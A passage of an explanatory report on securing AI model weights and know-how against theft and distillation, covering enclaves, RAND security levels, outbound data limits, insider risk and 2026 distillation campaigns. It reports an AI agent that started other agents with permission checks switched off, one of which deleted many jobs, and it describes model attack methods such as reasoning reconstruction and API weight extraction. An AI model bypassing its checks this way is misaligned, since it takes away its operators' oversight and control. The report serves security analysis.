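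The chipmakers said they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its enclave. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks are out of scope for its products too. Intel had advised customers to protect their machines physically.

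This advice is reasonable for a cloud company whose customers never enter the building. Developers have the most use for binding when a customer keeps the server on its own premises. The advice does not help there, and binding is at its weakest, because the customer is the one the developer needs to keep out.

It is unclear how well the AI chip's own memory would withstand a physical attack. Chrapek and colleagues write that the H100 does not encrypt its memory but that Nvidia's next generation does. Yin and Wang say that even the newer B300 relies on access controls rather than encryption. This memory sits in the same package as the chip, so it is probably harder to reach than the memory modules in the 2025 attacks.

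A hospital would have little reason to attack its own server, since it can already use the model and would risk a lawsuit. Neither consideration would deter a foreign intelligence service, which could buy the model through a front company. It would need to attack only one machine successfully to obtain a file that runs anywhere.

### What the developer gains and gives up

Binding a model to particular hardware lets a developer sell to customers who would never use an API because their data cannot leave their premises. These customers could still move their records elsewhere if they stopped trusting the developer, and they could use attestation to check which software was handling those records. Binding also protects the developer against ordinary copying, such as an employee taking the model file home.

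Customers who receive a hardware-bound model lose much of the freedom that usually comes with having the weights. Sakamoto and colleagues list the benefits of published weights: users can run them on different hardware, inspect them, fine-tune them, and use them as a starting point for other models. A bound model runs only on approved chips, and the developer has to approve any software that would inspect or retrain it. Customers may have to buy new machines because some older chips, such as Nvidia's A100, have no confidential mode. If the machine has to request the key each time it starts, the customer also depends on the developer's key server, much as players of Denuvo-protected games depend on Denuvo's servers.

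The developer, in turn, depends on a few chipmakers. If researchers find a flaw in an enclave, the developer can set the key server to refuse the affected chips, but it cannot take back weights that someone has already extracted. It could limit the damage by offering only older models in this form, since a rival would gain less from stealing them. A leading model that a state would want to steal is at much greater risk on locked hardware at the customer's premises than on a server the customer cannot physically access.

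## Keeping model weights on the developer's own servers

API access is the strongest copy protection in ordinary commercial use because the customer never holds the model weights. Copy locks and enclaves, by contrast, have to work on a machine that somebody else controls. API access also needs no new mathematics or special chips.

A closed model is stored in a small number of data centres compared with the millions of computers that hold a popular game. Those data centres still contain many copies, because each group of chips that answers requests needs its own. A developer running a one-terabyte model on 100,000 chips, with eight chips per copy, would have 12,500 copies in use at once. But the developer can protect them all with the same guards, passwords and network controls, which a game publisher cannot do in its customers' homes.

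The developer can also cut off a user. Anthropic had to do so in April 2026, after contractors at companies that label data for it exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, the password a program uses to reach a model. Anthropic disclosed the case in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. Cancelling a key would not have recovered the weights if the contractors had taken them.

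A single theft of the weights is enough to defeat the protection, as a single crack is for a game, so the developer has to keep out every capable attacker for as long as the model is worth stealing.

### Leaks so far

Both leaks RAND counted began with files that a developer had given to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. API access would have prevented both leaks, since neither the researchers nor the customer would have had a file to pass on.

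In October 2022 NovelAI, a small American company with an AI image generator, announced that someone had broken into its account on GitHub, a website where programmers store code, and taken proprietary software. The files that then circulated online included the company's models. This is probably the closest public example of a thief taking weights from a developer's own systems, although the *International AI Safety Report* does not appear to have counted it. NovelAI had built its image models on Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the thief saved much less than the cost of training a leading model.

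Three cases in four years is not many, but the public record may well be incomplete. A state that had copied a leading model would have no reason to announce it, and the developer might never notice, because its own copy would still be there.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways an attacker might obtain model weights, including stolen passwords, software flaws, tampering with a supplier's products, and physical access to the machines. RAND found evidence that attackers had successfully used most of these methods, though not necessarily against an AI company. The list also includes some methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to appear soon, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

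RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
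| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in most of their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The sums are the attackers' assumed budgets, not exact prices for breaking in. Even so, SL3 seems too low for a leading model, because a rival or a state that valued the model at hundreds of millions of dollars would consider $10 million a low price for stealing it. Only SL5 is designed for an attacker whose budget exceeds the model's likely commercial value, and a state might still spend that much for a military advantage.

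A company can reach SL3 with methods that other careful companies already use. It keeps every copy of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and reduces the number of people who can access the weights. Staff use them only through copy-resistant interfaces. The company also runs a programme to detect employees who might steal the weights or help someone else do so.

SL5 also requires changes to the building and the machines. Training and research take place on networks with no outside connection, and physical devices limit how much data can leave any network that holds weights. RAND calls for new hardware that would store the weights and release only the model's answers, much as banks use sealed devices that sign transactions without revealing the key. Enclaves are a step towards such hardware.

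RAND estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker by asking its experts, discussing the results in workshops and taking rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. The levels are a useful common vocabulary, but an SL3 rating is an informed judgement about what a company could withstand, not the result of a test against a criminal syndicate.

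### Limiting outgoing data

The size of a weights file helps the developer. Most stolen secrets are small enough to leave a network in seconds, whereas a leading model takes up a terabyte or more. The time needed to send it is

*time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits sent per second*

A terabyte contains 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could transfer it out in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, the transfer would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

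| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Time to send it at half the size | Share of the terabyte sent in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | All |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 11% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 1% |

A delay of 93 days gives the developer time to notice the theft. If the security team finds the leak within a day, a thief limited to one megabit per second will have copied about 1% of the file, which is useless without the rest. The delay alone would not protect the model, since the weights would still be valuable after 93 days.

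Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes them as "preliminary" and as one of more than 100 security controls. (ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a tier in Anthropic's own policy, distinct from RAND's SL3.) The system monitors for unusual amounts of outgoing data and can block suspicious traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become so low that a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed, even after taking over much of Anthropic's other systems. It also found that setting limits required it to learn where its data was going, which helped it detect other attacks.

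An attacker can shorten the delay by compressing the weights. Lossless compression saves relatively little because trained weights look almost random, but rounding each weight from one byte to half a byte cuts the 93 days to 46. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing, which might be a quarter of the size of its own file.

The limit also has to cover the combined traffic of all outgoing connections, because an attacker may be able to use more than one. With 100 connections, each limited to one megabit per second, an attacker could send out the terabyte in 22 hours.

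Legitimate traffic makes it difficult to keep the total amount of data leaving a data centre low. Suppose a data centre sends customers a million tokens of text a second, and each token takes up four bytes. That is 32 megabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte of model weights in under three days. The developer can compare the data leaving the building with the answers the model produced, and investigate any difference. A thief who could hide stolen data in only 1% of this traffic would need about 290 days. Images and video take up far more space than text, so a thief could hide more data in the traffic of a service that produces them.

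The developer also has to move the weights itself. At one megabit per second, installing a new model in a second data centre would take three months. The developer therefore needs fast connections, and the speed limit gives no protection if a thief can redirect one of them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic restricts where its cloud storage can be located and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved places. These controls may matter as much as the speed limit.

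### Drives, staff and AI agents

Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from copying the weights onto a portable drive. At one gigabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes about 17 minutes, and the drive fits in a pocket. Guards, locked server cages and searches at the door protect against this better than software does. Encrypting the stored weights also helps, because someone who removes a disk from a server cannot read the weights without the key.

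Employees are harder to guard against, since some of them need to move the weights or change the limits as part of their job. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Suppose 100 employees can reach the weights and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of working for an attacker. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.5%. If access requires two people, the attacker needs at least two of the 100, and the chance falls to about 0.5%. The real reduction would be smaller, because a state that has recruited one employee can use that person to find another, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

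A cheaper measure is to cut the number of employees with access to the weights from 100 to 20. The chance that at least one of them works for an attacker is then about 2%, even without the second signature.

AI agents increasingly use the same internal systems as employees and can cause the same problems. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its monitoring did not cover the agents. It discovered the problem because the jobs were missing.

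Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, although its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all sensitive use. Nobody has suggested that the agent accessed or tried to access the weights. But an outsider who tricked an agent that had an employee's permissions could get much of what a bribed employee could provide, without having to bribe anyone.

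### Know-how is harder to hold

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examined the methods used to build models. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes an AI system noticeably better or cheaper. An insight might fit on one page of text, about 24,000 bits, which takes about a fortieth of a second to send at one megabit per second. A transfer limit that makes copying the weights take three months therefore has no practical effect on copying such an insight.

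An insight can often leak without crossing the network. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of researchers, who change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which insights can leak. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as spies and careless conversations, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A developer cannot easily prevent an amateur from overhearing a conversation in a bar, even though it can prevent one from copying a terabyte of data.

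In October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer has pleaded not guilty. A hidden microphone would be better suited to stealing plans and methods than weights.

A thief who steals know-how instead of weights still has to pay for training, but pays less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year's worth of improvements could cut the cost of a $300 million training run to roughly $100 million. Unlike stolen weights, which don't improve on their own, the methods would also help the thief train the next model.

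Insights can also be dangerous in themselves. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A thief who wanted such a discovery might need only the paper describing it, not the model.

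Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker. The lowest two consist mostly of good practice that many leading developers may already follow. The third adds formal rules on which documents are sensitive, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, separated networks and checks on suppliers. The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the knowledge their work requires, so that a researcher who knows one of ten important methods can reveal only that one.

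A company can choose different security levels for different assets, such as the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. But protecting the insights also requires protecting the weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods that produced them.

### How secure the leading developers are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which means they could keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Faisal notes that Reuters could not verify the report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) adds that the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models.

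Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, supported the rating, telling the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider cannot see most of the controls and might underestimate them, but an outsider might also miss weaknesses.

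According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August that its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists (hackers with political aims) and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. It said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could stop such attackers. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so by this account Anthropic may fall a little short of it, as the newspaper's sources said.

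The August report lists ten controls, including the limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly identity checks on holders of powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. This is a sensible precaution because the caveats could help attackers, but it leaves customers and governments unable to tell whether the limits on outgoing data now work as Anthropic hoped in 2025.

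AI developers often keep model weights on servers that belong to cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's weights can be no safer than the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. The post argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose staff run the machines. Anthropic replied that a change to the policy in May had put sophisticated insiders out of scope.

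Theft by a single cloud company employee working for a state is more plausible than theft ordered by the company itself, because a large cloud company would have much to lose if it were caught stealing from an important customer. The developer cannot vet or dismiss that employee, so it depends on the cloud company's defences as well as its own.

Attackers have also entered through suppliers. In October 2026 researchers at the security startup Cathedral announced that their AI agents had used third-party software to break into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused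 Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its flaw-reporting programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

The separation between Anthropic's office systems and its weights seems to have held. That is some evidence in the company's favour, although Cathedral was not a state agency with a year to work on the attack. Internal messages are also one place where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would expect to find know-how.

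### What stronger security would cost

Reaching the higher levels would change researchers' daily work. Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can access. She warned that these steps could slow model development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

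On an isolated network, a researcher cannot download new software, look something up online or work from home. Someone has to inspect everything that goes in or out. AI agents, which do a growing share of the work, would face the same restrictions. If these restrictions made research 10% slower, the developer would fall about five weeks behind an unrestricted rival over a year. That is a serious disadvantage in an industry where the best models may lead by only a few months.

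Servers that answer customers are easier to isolate than servers used for research. A customer-facing server only needs to receive requests and send back answers, so the developer can close nearly every other connection. Research is much less predictable, because people try new tools and move large amounts of data. A developer could therefore lock down its customer-facing servers long before its research servers. The newest model, which a thief would want most, would then be less protected during its first months, which it spends in research.

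Protecting know-how at the highest levels would be even more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Compartmentalisation also keeps colleagues from learning from each other, which is the source of many improvements. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help, and the buildings and vetting programmes could take years to prepare.

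Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and lend the companies its expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, put more of the responsibility on the companies, which she said "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". A requirement that applied to every leading US developer would remove part of the competitive disadvantage, because rivals would have to slow down too, but it would not bind developers in other countries.

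Anthropic expects the gap between attackers and defenders to grow, because it keeps adding computers from different suppliers, some less secure than others, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive to rivals as it checks customers more carefully and makes its models' answers less useful for training imitations.

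## Copying what a model does without taking its weights

A rival can imitate a closed AI model without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's answers. Server security does not prevent this, because the developer sends out those answers deliberately.

### How distillation works

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes the simplest form of this copying, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model.

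1. **Choose questions.** The copier decides which skill it wants, such as programming, and writes or collects questions that require it.
2. **Collect answers.** The copier sends the questions to the teacher and stores the replies, usually discarding poor ones.
3. **Train on the pairs.** The training algorithm shows the student each question and adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answer more likely.

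In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project that used answers from OpenAI's o1 to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The case appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can pay for an expensive answer once and then reuse it.

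The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A student model trained on such grades learns from its own attempts, so it doesn't have to copy Claude's wording.

The student acquires the skills that the questions covered, as far as its size and earlier training allow. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, says that distillation transfers skills "with minimal performance loss". That is more believable for a narrow task than for a whole model. AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing, and the chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations also fell short of its teacher. Answers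 from a particular teacher sometimes even make a student worse, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

A student model may not learn its teacher's refusals, because whoever trains it can leave them out of the training examples. Anthropic warns that distilled models are therefore unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, although the company that trains the student could add its own.

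### Recovering actual weights through an API

Researchers have used an API to recover some of a model's real weights, but only a small part. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, targeted the last layer of a language model. This layer takes a list of *h* numbers, which represent the text so far, and converts it into a score for every token the model could produce next:

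*scores = W × list of h numbers*

*W* is the table of weights in the last layer. A model may score tens of thousands of possible tokens, but every set of scores is a mixture of the same *h* patterns, where *h* is usually only a few thousand. Anyone with enough sets of scores can calculate *h* and recover *W*, except for a mathematical transformation that the scores don't determine.

APIs at the time showed customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let them raise or lower individual tokens' scores. Together, these features let customers work out the scores of all the other tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the hidden dimension, *h*, of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction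 in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

The last layer is useless without the others. In the largest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested, which has 65 billion weights, the last layer contains 8,192 × 32,000 of them, or about 0.4%. Methods that recover an entire network work only on much smaller and simpler networks.

OpenAI and Google were able to make the attack harder by changing their APIs, because it relied on particular API features. But distillation needs only the model's answers, which every customer has to receive.

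### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

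Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

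In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) gives the total as more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

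On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing these four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling US AI models. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also alleged that Moonshot had used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, anyone can now download a model that has some of the closed model's abilities.

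The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. But SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they presented no direct evidence that the government had directed the campaigns. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the accused companies. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both championed the investigation.

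None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official cited by AsiaOne said the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

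Some large American companies also defended distillation, though not the use of fraudulent accounts. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with taking data without permission. Meta, Microsoft and others co-signed it. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that several prominent American developers had also based products on Chinese open models. Unlike Anthropic, the developers of those models had released them for others to use.

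### What the answers cost

The price of a distillation campaign is roughly

*number of exchanges × tokens per exchange × price per token*

If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account used 2,000 tokens, the answers would have cost $480,000 at $15 per million tokens. But 2,000 is probably too low, because the companies wanted long reasoning and programming tasks. Interconnects suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would bring the total to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens and the cost to $2.3 million to $6 million.

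| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Estimated cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | $23,000–$56,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | $0.5–1.3 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | $2.0–4.9 million |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | $4.3–10.8 million |

The table applies Interconnects' range and the $15 price to each campaign. The companies may have paid much less, since SecureWorld reports that the proxy services charge a fraction of official prices. The estimates leave out any exchanges that Anthropic missed and all the answers the companies took from other developers.

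A bill of $6 million is about 2% of a $300 million training run, but a distiller does not save the other 98%. It first has to train a capable student on an enormous amount of ordinary text, or the teacher's answers won't be of much use. Moonshot still had to pay for the computing that trained K3. Distillation mostly replaces later work, such as paying experts to write good examples and finding out by trial and error which training tasks help.

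The US agencies made a similar argument about DeepSeek, which became famous for reporting that it had trained its V3 model for $5.6 million. They called the figure misleading because it left out "the true cost of the data" obtained through distillation. If that means the price DeepSeek paid for answers, the correction may be small. All the Claude exchanges in the table would add at most 1% to the figure, though DeepSeek also used other companies' models. The objection makes more sense if the true cost includes what American developers spent building the teacher models. Most of the models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled also came out after it published the figure in December 2024, so they could have helped only with later versions.

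### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The amount of data is large enough to matter. Interconnects compares the estimated 150 billion to 400 billion tokens with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to train Olmo 3, an open model, and considers a tenfold increase in such a set very reasonable. But the amounts differ greatly between companies. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would come to less than 4 billion tokens, under a fifth of Olmo 3's set. Volume is also a crude measure, because a developer still has to work out which answers improve its student model.

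Distillation probably explains how quickly a Chinese company can add a particular skill after an American rival does better than how the company can build a model with trillions of weights. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the American model's answers, which only the companies themselves can do.

Developers who rely on a teacher model also face risks. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time as methods of detecting and limiting distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

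### Spotting linked accounts

No barrier can completely protect a function that customers can learn by asking questions, but a developer can make learning it slower and more expensive. One way is to find and close the accounts that belong to a distillation campaign. Anthropic reports that shared payment details, identical request patterns and synchronised timing exposed some of DeepSeek's accounts. A careful distiller can avoid such clues, and the developer then has only the questions themselves as evidence.

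*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether the questions users send are enough to detect copying. Khilar designed detectors using about a million real chatbot messages, then tried them on 17 later weeks of traffic not used in the design. Each test added 50 linked accounts, which together asked questions from a training dataset. No account sent more questions than a typical user would.

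Detectors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing. A detector that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. When the linked accounts mixed in ordinary questions as a disguise, Khilar's best detector still caught them in 50–96% of weeks.

Disguise also made the campaigns less useful to the copier. Khilar trained a small student model on 3,000 exchanges from each kind of campaign and measured how much it improved at mathematics. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one did. The copier might recover some of the lost improvement by asking more questions, but this would cost more and give the developer more to detect.

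These results come from conditions that favoured the developer. The linked accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test, and Khilar found no reliable detector for shares of 2.5% or less. Alibaba's alleged 25,000 accounts would be 2.5% of the total on a service with a million active accounts, and a smaller share on a larger service. A campaign could also pass on real people's questions, as the proxy services can, and its traffic might then look exactly like ordinary use.

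Ordinary users can look like distillers too. In Khilar's tests, groups that ran a standard mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts, as someone comparing models might, set off the detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did. A developer that closed accounts automatically would regularly lock out honest evaluators.

Monitoring users' questions works better when combined with other evidence. When 30% of a campaign's accounts were already known, Khilar's system could find 96–100% of all the accounts, although this test assumed that the developer knew the size of the campaign. A developer that has traced a few accounts through their payments could use the method to find the others.

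### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Many people who use a chatbot for work send that many. A limit of 13 a day would halve what each account could collect, but the distiller could make up for it by opening another 25,000 accounts. The limit would also restrict honest customers.

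Limits are more useful when accounts are hard to get. Anthropic has therefore strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says distillers exploited most often. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately. These measures make each account more expensive for a distiller and add only a little paperwork for honest customers. However, some researchers and small companies may fail the checks.

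### Hiding the reasoning

Recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is especially valuable for training a student model because it shows how to reach an answer. Developers can withhold the reasoning or show customers only a summary.

Distillers have tried to recover models' reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A model's account of its reasoning can differ from how it actually reached the answer, but a student model may still learn from that account.

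Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data that distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that these safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. If a distiller had to pay for 10 to 100 times as many requests to obtain the same reasoning, a $6 million campaign would cost $60 million to $600 million, and the upper end is as much as it costs to train a leading model.

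This is the most impressive result so far for any defence against distillation, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. These figures would look the same whether a campaign had stopped or had learned to avoid detection.

The same month, the security company Xint announced that its researchers had used a flaw in OpenAI's systems to move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another. Townsend (2026) writes in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that this could have made distillation cheaper. A developer that hides a model's reasoning also has to protect it wherever the developer's systems store or reuse it.

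Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking the steps behind an answer. Anthropic's filters sometimes block legitimate requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that this happens in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but that customers may still have to pay for the blocked requests.

Even a filter with a low error rate can flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its filter catches 90% of the distillers but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 10,000 honest customers, so about three in ten flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

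### Answers that train badly

A developer could instead show the reasoning but alter it so that a student model learns little from it. Antidistillation Sampling, an early method, does this as the teacher model generates the text. At each step the teacher usually has several plausible next words, and the method favours those that a stand-in student would learn least from.

The final answers usually stay correct, but the reasoning can become unpleasant to read. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes ungrammatical text, nonsense words and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the reasoning sometimes switched to another language when the question was in English. Both distillers and customers who read the reasoning would notice these problems.

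Rewriting the finished reasoning seems to work better. The trace-rewriting paper reports that having a language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) removes the teacher's remarks to itself and reorders its intermediate conclusions. Human judges agreed that the rewritten reasoning kept the information, but students with up to 32 billion weights learned less from it.

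These tests used standard problems and students much smaller than K3. A real distiller could train a small student on a sample of the answers before buying millions more, and could discard the reasoning if it made the student worse. The distiller would still have the correct answers to train on, so altered reasoning probably slows distillation more than it stops it.

The US agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers, and not telling them. A distiller who knew would switch to another account. The agencies also say that developers should inform legitimate researchers of any changes, but a developer first has to recognise them, and Khilar's results suggest that evaluators are among the easiest users to mistake for distillers. An evaluator who unknowingly received weakened answers might report that a model is less capable, or less dangerous, than it is. The Next Web also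 objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers with no way of knowing. A customer whose request is blocked at least knows that something has gone wrong.

### Rewriting ordinary software

Imitating ordinary software is getting cheaper too. Compaq and Phoenix had to pay two separate groups of engineers to remake IBM's BIOS, whereas an AI model can now do much of the work of studying a program and writing a replacement.

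*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how Dan Blanchard used an AI coding agent in March 2026 to rewrite chardet, a library that detects the character encoding of a text file. Blanchard had maintained chardet for years under the LGPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The rewrite took about five working days, and the new version ran 48 times faster than the old one. Blanchard released it under the MIT licence, which has no such requirement.

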